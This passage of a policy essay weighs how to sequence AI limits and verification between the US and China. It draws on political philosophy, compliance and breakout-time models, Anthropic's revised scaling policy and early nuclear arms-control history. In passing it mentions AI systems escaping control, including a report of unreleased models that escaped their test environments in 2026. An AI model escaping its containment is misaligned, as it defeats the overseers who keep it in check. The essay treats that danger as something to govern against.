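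Simmons replies to Sen's mountain example that someone who wants only to be higher than before can ignore Everest, but someone who wants to reach the highest peak has to find out where it is, since the nearest slope may lead away from it. This reply is right but limited. Sen's argument shows that we can compare two arrangements as they stand, but not that we can compare them as stages on the way to a third.

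David Wiens, a political philosopher, also thought Sen's argument against ideal theory was incomplete. Something can be useful without being necessary or sufficient, as a travel guide to Argentina is for a holiday there. To defeat ideal theory, a critic has to show that the ideal gives reformers no information at all, which Wiens tries to do in *Against Ideal Guidance* (2014).

On his account, a political theory starts from basic values, such as freedom and equality, and assumptions about what the world allows, then derives the principles that best serve those values under those assumptions. An ideal is the set of principles we get from favourable assumptions. Rawls, for example, assumed a society that is closed to the outside and whose members want to obey just rules.

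Wiens then asks whether those assumptions match the real world. If they do, reformers can know this only by studying the real constraints and working out the best arrangement those constraints allow. By then they have found what they were looking for, so the ideal is redundant. If the assumptions do not match, reformers might still hope that the best feasible arrangement is the one that most resembles the ideal. But they can confirm this only by first finding the best feasible arrangement, again by studying the real constraints.

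Wiens's argument is strong against a treaty designed for states that will comply voluntarily. It is weaker against the end states that people propose for AI, because their designers already expect cheating and include inspectors. The designers' optimistic assumption is that the inspection tools will work. Whether they will is a question about the real world, which is where Wiens says the effort should go. He also admits he is pessimistic that anyone can find the best feasible arrangement. If nobody can, a rough ideal may still be worth having as a guess, so long as reformers test it before trusting it, as Wiens's argument requires, and are prepared to drop it.

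Reformers might instead use an ideal to compare real options, even if they never reach it. Wiens objects that a principle made for ideal conditions can rank options badly in other conditions. His example is Rawls's rule that inequalities are acceptable only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In one society the worst-off have 100 units and the richest have 13,000, while in another the worst-off have 90 and the richest have 4,500. The first is better under Rawls's rule. But if the richest got their 13,000 by threatening to move their money abroad, Wiens thinks the second society better respects people's equality, which is one of the values the rule was supposed to express.

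A compute threshold can fail in the same way once countries' training methods differ. One country's run at half the cap may then be more dangerous than another's run at twice the cap, so a regulator who uses the cap to compare them could misjudge the danger it was meant to limit.

### When more of the ideal is worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for an efficient market fails, meeting more of the others need not improve matters. A market is efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Their result shows that getting as much of an ideal as possible is not always best when the whole is out of reach, though reformers often assume it is. A textbook case is a monopoly that pollutes. It produces less than competing firms would, to keep its price high. If the government breaks it up but cannot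 control pollution, output and pollution both rise. The market then meets one more condition of efficiency, but the public may be worse off.

The same thing can happen with a cap on AI training. In the ideal, states A and B both keep the cap. Suppose B secretly breaks it and A cannot find out. Each state that exceeds the cap adds 20 points of harm, for the risk that its system causes an accident or escapes control. If only one state exceeds the cap, the power it gains over the other adds another 40 points. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

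| What the states do | Harm from accidents | Harm from imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both exceed it | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A keeps it, B secretly exceeds it | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A keeps it but holds chips in reserve, B secretly exceeds it | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If both states exceed the cap, they break two conditions of the ideal and the total is 40. If only B exceeds it, B breaks only one condition and the total is 60. A's compliance therefore meets one more condition of the ideal but makes the outcome worse.

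Let *a* be the accident harm from each state above the cap and *d* the harm from imbalance. One-sided restraint causes harm of *a* + *d* and a race causes 2*a*, so restraint is worse only when *d* is greater than *a*. People who mainly fear that a superintelligent system would escape everyone's control think that *a* is larger, so they have reason to favour restraint even if the rival cheats. People who mainly fear a rival's domination think that *d* is larger, so they have reason to match a rival that cheats. The size of *d* also depends on which state restrains itself. If the United States is ahead by about half a year, as ChinaTalk estimates, a short American slowdown might leave *d* close to zero.

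In the last row, A keeps to the cap but stores chips that it could use quickly if it discovered the cheating. I assumed this reduces the harm from imbalance to 10, which makes the arrangement better than a race. An ideal regime would have no reason to allow such a reserve and might well forbid it, since B could see it as preparation to break out of the agreement. But while nobody can check compliance, the reserve may belong in the best arrangement available.

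The condition for moving to the next stage should be how the regime's features work together, for example whether one party would detect another's violation in time to respond. A plan that moves on once "most" of the final regime's features are in place does not test this, because the number of features in place does not measure safety.

### The near hill and the distant peak

Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, took the problem further in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) illustrated it with a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. A market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote can run each of the four, which gives 81 possible societies. In today's society, a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets handle the rest. A market socialist gives today's society 50 points for justice. Her ideal, which she gives 100,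 keeps the market for private goods and puts the other three to a vote.

She could begin by letting voters decide about public goods. This moves society toward her ideal, but the wealthy may control the vote while incomes are still very unequal, so the score falls to 40. Or she could let officials set incomes. That might make the distribution fairer and raise the score to 60, but it gives experts power and moves society away from the self-government she wants. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues that it is almost certain to arise once an ideal consists of many institutions whose effects depend on one another.

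We can add a probability to his numbers. Suppose that she leaves the hill at 60 and goes down to 40, and that from there she reaches the ideal, worth 100, with probability *p* and otherwise stays where she is. The descent is worthwhile on average if 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) is more than 60, which means *p* must be above one third. If the ideal turns out to be worth only 70, *p* must be above two thirds. Counting the years that people spend in the valley would raise the required probability further.

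Gaus's deeper objection is that she knows neither *p* nor the height of the peak. We can check predictions about our own society against what happens, but not predictions about a society very different from it. An error about one institution also leads to errors about the institutions connected with it. Even if ten predictions were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time, and the result can be worse when one error leads to another. Gaus expects the ideal to change as people approach it, and thinks they may discover that they have passed it.

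For AI, the near hill might be a national licensing system, which an American regulator could run without anyone else's agreement. The valley might be a period in which American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's laboratories, with leaks and quarrels but no dependable checks yet. The far hill would be a regime that both countries trust. The case for crossing rests on estimates of a regime that nobody has seen, made by people who cannot predict what AI will be able to do in five years. But staying on the near hill may be no safer. In Gaus's example, the near hill stays at 60 points while the socialist decides, whereas a licensing system designed for today's models may protect less each year as AI advances.

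### Getting better at getting better

Jacob Barrett accepts Gaus's criticism of ideals and adds that reforms affect which reforms can follow. One change may create an interest group that defends it, which he calls *lock-in*, while another may provoke a *backlash* that reverses it. So even if reformers knew the ideal, they couldn't tell with any confidence which step would bring them closer to it. Barrett still doesn't recommend simply solving today's problems one at a time, because he agrees with Simmons that local solutions can block later ones.

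Barrett proposes judging a reform partly by its *progressiveness*, meaning how much it helps people to make further improvements, whatever those turn out to be. Progressiveness requires ways to learn what a reform has done, keep the reforms that worked and remove those that did not. Barrett argues that reformers can pursue it without knowing the ideally progressive society, which is as hard to identify as the ideally just one. They only have to find and fix particular obstacles to learning. For instance, politicians have an incentive to exaggerate what a reform will do and then to prevent anyone from measuring its effects.

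This suits AI better than a fixed blueprint does. It favours rules that collect information, such as compulsory incident reports, and rules that legislatures can easily change. It also gives some value to variety, because the European Union, California and South Korea already have different laws and can learn from each other's results, at least where the rules concern disclosure or testing. The comparison is less useful for a cap on training, since a dangerous model from the laxest jurisdiction could harm people in all of them.

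A bigger difficulty is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Barrett himself rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, and letting companies build superintelligence to see what happens would be such an experiment.

Unverified rules are also poor experiments. In *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, Barrett and Buchanan (2023) argue that experiments can show which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them, but that some yield no relevant information. Suppose a dangerous system appears while a cap is in force. If nobody can check compliance, nobody can tell whether the cap was too high and should be lowered, or somebody broke it and inspection should improve. Barrett and Buchanan also warn that people may not carry out the most informative experiments. With AI, governments will be most willing to allow inspections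 of data centres where they have nothing to hide.

Ideal theorists may have an answer to all this. In *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, a dissertation that Simmons supervised, Carroll concedes that a static ideal is inadequate because theorists know too little and the social world keeps changing, but wants to make the ideal dynamic rather than abandon it. If that means revising the goal as evidence comes in, Carroll's position differs little from Barrett's in practice. A provisional ideal still gives reformers something to plan toward, but the institutions built to pursue it may resist its revision.

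### Ideals and directions for AI

In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance that covered the technology, the politics around it, and a field called *ideal governance*. He used the last of these to ask what people should build if they could cooperate well enough to build it. He did not claim that they could, but assumed favourable conditions, as Rawls did.

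The ideal we hold can change what we do now, even if we never reach it. People who hope AI will take over only tedious work have a reason to support systems that assist workers, while those who hope it will take over all work have a reason to prepare a universal basic income.

Critics have long regarded ideals of this kind as dangerous. Karl Popper, writing against utopian politics in the 1940s, thought that people who are certain of a perfect end will use violence to reach it. Others object that one set of ideal institutions cannot suit people who want to live in very different ways. Defenders of ideal governance reply that an ideal can concern institutions and leave private lives alone, and that some utopias consist mainly of freedom to choose. They add that we can treat an ideal as a possible destination and change it when we think of a better one. It then works like a thought experiment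 and may even correct mistakes by making people spell out what they want.

This is a good answer for essays and seminars, but it is less convincing for an international authority with the power to close data centres, whose staff, budget and legal mandate would all depend on one account of the right end. Such an authority's rules would have to keep that account open to revision, because good intentions would not be enough.

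*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*, by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, tries to do without a single blueprint. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are the political positions people already hold, and the arrows show how each position should shift if superintelligence is a real prospect. For example, the paper argues that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone would bear some of its risk. A socialist and a libertarian start from different views of redistribution, but both have a reason to move some way toward sharing these benefits more widely, and they can agree on that move without agreeing on where it should stop.

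The approach greatly reduces the need for agreement, but it still has the earlier problems. The paper asks for both quick progress toward the benefits of AI and safety, and these arrows can point in opposite directions. Someone who always follows the nearest arrow may also end up on Gaus's near hill. And an arrow that is right in general can be wrong in a particular case. More openness about training methods usually improves safety, but in the cap example it would let state A's secret competitor go faster.

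### What a path needs when its end is uncertain

Reformers aiming at an end state that can be neither verified nor validated have less to guide them than Rawls's reformers, who at least knew what full compliance would achieve. Reformers without that knowledge can still ask how well a step would work under each end state people take seriously.

| Step | If the end is a halt | If it is licensed development | If it is a joint laboratory |
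|---|---|---|---|
| Register every new AI chip at the factory | Helps inspectors find forbidden projects | Shows the authority who could train a large model | Helps members look for rival projects |
| Test inspection methods at a few sites | Helps | Helps | Helps, mainly outside the laboratory |
| Ban large training runs for five years | Begins the halt | Gives time to set up the authority, if the ban ends | Gives time to negotiate, if the ban ends |
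| Merge the leading companies' frontier work | Leaves fewer projects to stop, but creates a powerful body that wants to continue | Leaves the authority with one licensee it can hardly refuse | Begins the project |

States could take the first two steps immediately, without agreeing on a final goal. Sen's argument holds here despite Simmons's reply, because a step that improves the situation on every plausible route does not require choosing one. The merger, however, closes some routes, and states that have not chosen between a licensing authority and a joint laboratory should not join it just because it looks like cooperation. The ban is an intermediate case because two of the three groups support it only if it is temporary.

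Reformers also need a common standard for calling one situation worse than another, which Wiens would call their basic values. The standard can be minimal. Two governments that disagree about the good society may both want to avoid losing control of an AI system, and they can rank the steps of a plan by that risk. Even that shared aim is not certain. China's official framework warns of AI that escapes human control, while Trump has called similar warnings a hoax.

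Steps should also produce separate evidence about compliance with a rule and the rule's adequacy. To test verification, engineers at a trial site can hide a forbidden training run and record whether inspectors find it. To test validation, a trusted team in a secure facility can use the best current methods to train a model just under the cap, then measure what it can do. If the model is dangerous, the cap is too high. The second test is risky because it means building the kind of system the rule was meant to prevent. The team would also have to repeat it as methods improved.

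Somebody must then have the authority to act on the results, including by giving up the end state. A plan can name a body to do this, set a date for its first review and specify in advance which findings would lead to a change of course. If everyone on the body favours the same end state, the review will probably confirm it. Good evidence does not settle whether the people under the restrictions have reason to accept the body's decisions, which is a question of legitimacy.

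States need to agree on the ideal before they take the first step that would be hard to undo and that some of the serious candidates for the final regime would rule out. Until then, insisting on agreement mostly causes delay. But with AI, states may reach that point without choosing to, if a company merges with its rivals or a government takes over a laboratory in a crisis.

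## Should limits come before the means to check them?

States can start a transition before they agree where it should end, but they must still choose what to do first. They could build inspection tools and delay limits until the tools work, or they could limit AI development now, relying on trust and whatever their intelligence services can find out, and build the tools while the limit lasts. If meters inside AI chips are not in wide use before the middle of 2032, as Samar Ansari's estimates imply, a state that insists on having them first will go without a limit for more than five years.

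### The case for checks first

A limit that nobody can verify binds only the honest party. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, Washington may give up its advantage in the century's most important technology. She also argues that if Beijing restrains its developers but believes American laboratories are secretly continuing, it has every reason to break the deal. She concludes that restraint is rational only for a party that is confident enough of the other's restraint.

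An unverified limit also gives people a reason to hide large projects. While training runs of any size are legal, a company that declares them risks little beyond some trade secrets. Once a cap exists, the owner of an oversized project has to conceal it, and may scatter it among small sites that inspectors will struggle to find years later. An honest count of chips and projects should therefore come before the cap. And if a rival is caught breaking the first agreement, the politicians who argued for it will find it hard to win support for another.

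Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so she wants states to agree now on warning signs and on which kinds of development should slow or pause when the signs appear. Examples are a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, or unusual growth in the computing power a developer uses. States would then have agreed on the limits before they had to obey them. But somebody has to notice the signs, and a state can hide how much of its research is automated at least as easily as it can hide a training run.

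### The case for limits first

People who would rather limit AI first reply that verification tools may be out of date before they work. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on AI safety in his own name, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took about four months to train a model at the cap of 10^26 FLOP. After four years of halving, about 160 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Inspections designed during those years for sites with thousands of chips would be aimed at the wrong sites. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, and Carlsmith expects that a pause would itself slow this progress, especially if it left researchers with fewer chips for their experiments.

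Researchers could also use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on *alignment* (getting AI systems to act as people intend). He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, whose organisation brings governments and AI companies together, calls a slowdown a "precondition". He would use the time to build checks against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents.

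A weak deal may lead to a strong one in other ways too. A government that has promised to hold a rival to a limit has a reason to pay for better ways of doing so, and its officials learn from each dispute what they need to measure. But officials who already have a deal may feel less urgency about replacing it. Negotiators can reduce that danger by including money for better tools, and a date for testing them, in the weak deal.

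Delaying superintelligence could prolong other dangers. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and uses a figure of 0.1 per cent for the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether we care mainly about humanity's long future or about people now alive. Carlsmith thinks delays of some years could easily meet this threshold, though delays of decades might not.

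### When does compliance pay?

Wagman advises making cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice. A small model shows how much detection that takes.

Suppose a party gains *G* if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. It loses *L* if others catch it in time to respond. It gets *S* from complying, which includes the safety it enjoys when everyone slows down. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The party complies when *S* is at least that large. Rearranged, the condition is

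*p* ≥ (*G* − *S*) / (*G* + *L*).

All numbers below are invented, and only the differences between rows are meaningful. In every row, *L* is 5 and *S* is 1.

| Limit | Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mild limit, such as a short delay before release | 4 | 1/3 |
| A cap that holds everyone well below what they could build | 10 | 0.6 |
| A ban on something that would bring near-permanent dominance | 1,000 | More than 0.99 |

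A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, up to a point. If *L* rises from 5 to 20 in the middle row, the party complies at a detection chance of 0.3. In the last row, *L* would have to be about 665 to lower the required detection chance to 0.6. It is hard to think of a trade sanction that would hurt a government two-thirds as much as permanent dominance would please it. A state that had achieved such dominance might not suffer the penalty.

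We can also use the condition to find which limits the available detection can support. With the same *L* and *S*, a detection chance of 0.3 supports a limit whose violation is worth up to about 3.6, and a chance of 0.9 supports one worth 55. Governments can therefore match the strictness of each limit to the detection available now and tighten the limit as detection improves. They do not have to choose one order for the whole transition, because they can adopt mild limits before the tools exist and strict ones afterwards.

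Some proposals already have roughly this shape. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from easy to hard, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, which in the model means that *G* is small. He may be right, but detection would be poor too, because the pace of research inside a laboratory is nearly invisible from outside. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially by decades, would reach its final form in stages.

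The table does not show that tightening a limit also makes violations harder to detect. A lower cap covers smaller sites, which are harder to find, so a stricter limit needs better detection while inspectors become less able to provide it. The rule can also lead to a limit too mild to protect anyone. If detection supports only a small *G* and safety requires a strict cap, the model implies that the strict cap will probably fail, but not that the mild one is adequate. Governments would then have to raise the penalty, or accept that a rival may cheat and hold chips in reserve.

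### Detection in time

Inspectors need to discover a violation in time to stop it. *Breakout time* is how long a party that breaks or leaves a limit needs to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Detection and response together must take less time than the breakout time.

Suppose breakout takes eight months. Inspectors need three months to find the violation, governments need two to confirm it and agree on a response, and the response takes one month to work. That adds up to six months, leaving two to spare. If better training methods cut breakout to five months, the same process would finish a month too late.

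Breakout time also affects *p*. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation in any given month, and a response takes two months:

| Breakout time | Months in which detection is still useful | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 0.89 |
| 7 months | 5 | 0.67 |
| 4 months | 2 | 0.36 |

The middle limit in the first table needed a chance of 0.6. With equally good inspectors, it would hold if the breakout time were seven months and fail if it were four.

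Breakout from a cap on training runs can be very quick. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days, so a state that lawfully keeps that many chips to serve customers could break the cap between monthly inspections. A cap therefore needs either a companion rule about the chips or both sensors that raise an alarm within hours and a response the parties have agreed in advance. Carlsmith mentions a drastic version, in which states deliberately build their approved data centres where others could attack them if the agreement collapsed.

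If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If AI systems did the research and the halving time fell to two months, the first developer would need less than seven months. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident in its limits on computing for at least a few years, particularly if it tightened them as algorithms improved, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

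Some checks may even shorten breakout time. An international body that judges whether a new model is safe may need to see the developer's secret methods. Carlsmith warns that if some of the body's staff report to a rival government, those methods could end up in projects the agreement forbids.

### What the model leaves out

A party that fears the technology itself gains little from cheating. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if your rival does, but if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard model of an arms race, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Carlsmith's example is closer to a *stag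 hunt*, in which each side does best to cooperate as long as the other does.

In the compliance model, fear reduces *G*. If a government thinks the danger to itself wipes out 8 of the 10 points it would gain by cheating, a one-in-seven chance of detection is enough to make it comply. If fear lowers *G* below *S*, the government will comply without inspectors.

The danger that leaders believe in is what matters, and they disagree about it. Kyle Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off and worry more about political and social disruption. Trump has called the American warnings a hoax. Convincing evidence about the danger would therefore partly substitute for inspectors, which is a good reason to fund research on validation even while verification is the immediate obstacle.

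Mistrust, by contrast, raises the detection chance needed. The model gives a party 1 point for complying, but a government that expects its rival to cheat anyway will expect complying to hurt. If it puts *S* at −4, the detection chance needed in the middle row rises from 0.6 to 0.93. Better inspection of the mistrustful government would not remove the cause, because that government needs reassurance about its rival. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling.

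Misreading has a similar effect. If a party that complies faces a one-in-four chance of being falsely accused and receiving the full penalty, complying is worth less and the requirement rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Governments can misread proposals as well as sensor readings. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which took Amodei's call for a slower pace as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

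Finally, companies, governments and voters within a state can want different things. A company may profit from a breach that harms its country, and a new government may abandon an agreement that inspectors were enforcing well. Voters can also keep a limit in place. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but that figure does not show what they would give up to slow it.

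### Tests for a stage

The model and its omissions suggest four tests for any stage of a transition.

Each stage should be useful even if no later stage follows, because the condition for entering the next one may never be met, or an election may end the programme. A channel for reporting AI accidents is useful on its own, since it can prevent a misunderstanding whether or not a treaty follows. An office that exists only to prepare for a treaty is useless if nobody signs one.

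A limit that cannot yet be verified should give neither side a lasting advantage, because a party that expects to end up permanently worse off has no reason to comply. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it in second place for good, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. A freeze that leaves everyone where they stand preserves the American lead, so a short freeze with a fixed review is easier for Beijing to accept than an open-ended one. Limits can also give some companies an advantage. The Times of Israel reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everybody.

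The stage should improve the means of checking compliance, because the staging rule allows a limit to become stricter only when detection improves. A voluntary cap with no records does not do this, even if everyone obeys it, but the same cap with hourly registers does if they are kept in a form that inspectors could use later.

A limit should be reversible where possible, because it may turn out to be wrong. But if one party can undo it overnight, breakout time is short, so the parties should be able to lift a limit quickly if they act together and only slowly if one acts alone. Some steps are irreversible, such as showing a secret to a rival's inspectors.

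Factory registration of new chips and trials at a few test sites do well on all four, and they were also the steps that helped under every end state considered earlier. Supporters of both orders can back them now. But neither step slows anyone down, so people who think the danger is close will want a limit as well.

### Acting alone

A state or company that limits only itself does not have to trust anyone else. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to do this. A developer that is ahead can *burn a lead*, spending its advantage on safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Burning a lead is possible only while the lead lasts. Dropping out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before, although the developer that drops out can share its safety research with all of them.

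Limiting companies' computing power would use up part of the American lead, so ChinaTalk also considers an alternative for the United States, which is to make companies hold back finished models for longer. This might not shrink the lead, because Chinese developers learn from each American release. If the models came out six months later, those developers would lose about six months of material. But delaying releases does not slow training, and it would not have stopped the models that escaped their test environments in 2026, which Salib's article notes were unreleased.

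AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also starts with domestic measures. The group's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks the reverse order may be better, partly because weaker American models would slow China too. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* expects that if Washington slowed down and offered mutual audits, Beijing would have strong reasons to accept. The offer would at least be easy to make. But nothing Beijing said in the autumn of 2026 suggests that it would accept quickly, and josefely argues that a unilateral slowdown does not work.

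Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more capable models. It pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

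The pledge set a limit but gave no outsider the authority to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic faced no penalty beyond criticism for withdrawing it. If its competitors carried on, a pause would also have brought Anthropic little safety in return for a large commercial loss. With *S* and *L* both that small, we would expect from the model that the pledge would fail when it became expensive. Under the new condition, Anthropic promises to use up a lead, and it judges for itself how large a lead is significant.

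One defence of the change is that if the more careful company stops, a less careful one may reach the dangerous capability first, as in Carlsmith's comparison of 50 and 60 per cent. But most companies think they are the careful one, so most could make this argument.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would learn this, or why we should expect it to stop if it did.

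Anthropic's other unilateral commitment has fared better. In September it promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects these evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. A company gives up much less by keeping this commitment than by pausing, and the commitment leaves better checks in place. But it has also slipped. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received full access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

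Amodei now wants legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A law would stop any one company from dropping the promise when keeping it became expensive, and Congress could pass it without an agreement with China.

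## What happened when states limited weapons they could not yet verify?

Several times since 1945, governments have had to decide whether to limit a weapon before anyone could confirm that a rival was obeying. They have sometimes agreed to limits first and sometimes waited for a way to verify them. Historians and official records cover six cases well enough to compare them. These cases cannot supply the probabilities the compliance model needs, but they show how governments behaved when the chance of detection was low.

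### 1946: controls first or prohibition first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

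The plan made verification easier by allowing only the authority to run dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to work out what a national plant was making, because its existence would already be a violation. Baruch's speech, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, and that one that seized the authority's plants on its own soil might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

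Under the American proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, while a committee studied how to ensure compliance. Only the United States had any bombs at the time, so the first stage would have disarmed it while the Soviet Union gave up nothing it already had.

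Either order left one side exposed. Vannevar Bush, a scientist who helped to prepare the American position, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and nobody could tell Moscow when the United States would give them up. The United States answered that it would do so once the safeguards made every state secure, but it set no test for when that condition had been met. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows this answer through three years of talks.

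American officials had argued over this vagueness before the talks began. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted explicit stages so that Americans would know what position they were in if another state cheated. The consultants who drafted the report behind Baruch's plan thought that writing distrust of other nations into the proposal was bad tactics, and they left most of the schedule to the negotiators. The negotiators never settled it. According to Wu, they could not even agree on what "destruction" meant, because dismantling a bomb leaves behind the nuclear fuel, the dangerous part.

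They also disagreed about who should decide when one stage was complete and the next could start. Most members of the UN commission wanted the commission to decide. In December 1946 it had approved its first report, based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could therefore expect to lose any later vote on whether the Americans had to disarm.

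The commission's scientists found no technical reason to think control was impossible, although they relied mainly on information that the United States had chosen to release. The plan relied on a 1946 belief that uranium ore was rare enough to control at the mines, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory (Summerscales 2026). The UN suspended the talks in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

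Historians still dispute whether the order of the stages caused the Baruch Plan's failure or gave Stalin an excuse. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On this view no sequence would have worked. But the Soviet position did shift. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and in January 1952 Soviet diplomats accepted that prohibition and control could take effect at the same moment. They still rejected a control body with wide powers to interfere. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, which made the order of the stages easier to negotiate but did not make access easier to negotiate.

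J. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the report that Baruch's plan built on, thought Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the plan failed. He also blamed the Americans for preaching openness while guarding their secrets, and for relying on the UN instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

### 1961: no stage may favour one side

The superpowers returned to the problem of stages when both had large arsenals. In the summer of 1961, John McCloy of the United States and Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union negotiated principles for "general and complete disarmament", which would have left states with little more than police forces. They published the principles that September in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961).

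Two of the principles concern the transition itself. The first is that a new stage should begin only after a review has confirmed that the parties have carried out and verified every measure in the last one, and that any new means of checking are ready. The second is that the measures should be balanced, so that no state or group of states gains a military advantage at any stage. Both plans of 1946 failed to meet the second principle. Gromyko's first stage favoured the Soviet Union, and Baruch's plan favoured the United States until it gave up its bombs.

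A balanced stage is very hard to design when only one side has the weapon, because the sides have different things to give up. Negotiators would have had to trade bombs against armies or inspections, with no common unit for comparing them. Balance is easier once the sides are roughly equal, but by then the weapon the agreement was meant to prevent already exists in large numbers.

The 1961 principles also give each stage a time limit and make the next stage depend on verification, but they do not settle what happens if the time runs out before the inspectors are ready. Zorin had wanted a fixed final date for the whole programme, while McCloy had wanted to examine progress at each stage.

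The negotiators left out the hardest question, whether inspectors could check the forces a state kept. The Americans had proposed a sentence requiring inspectors to verify both that a state had destroyed what it promised and that its remaining forces did not exceed the agreed level. An inspector who watches soldiers scrap 100 tanks learns that 100 tanks are gone, but not how many remain. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), Zorin replied that control beyond the disarmament measures becomes intelligence gathering.

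In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Washington to drop the sentence because rejecting an otherwise acceptable text over it would look like a pretext. Once the two governments stopped discussing what verification covered, they could agree that every stage needed it. They submitted rival disarmament plans in 1962, but neither became a treaty.

American officials were unsure whether Moscow wanted an agreement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period quotes an intelligence estimate from April 1961, in which analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw political gains in campaigning for disarmament but could not tell how much those leaders wanted to reach agreements.

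### The moratorium on nuclear tests

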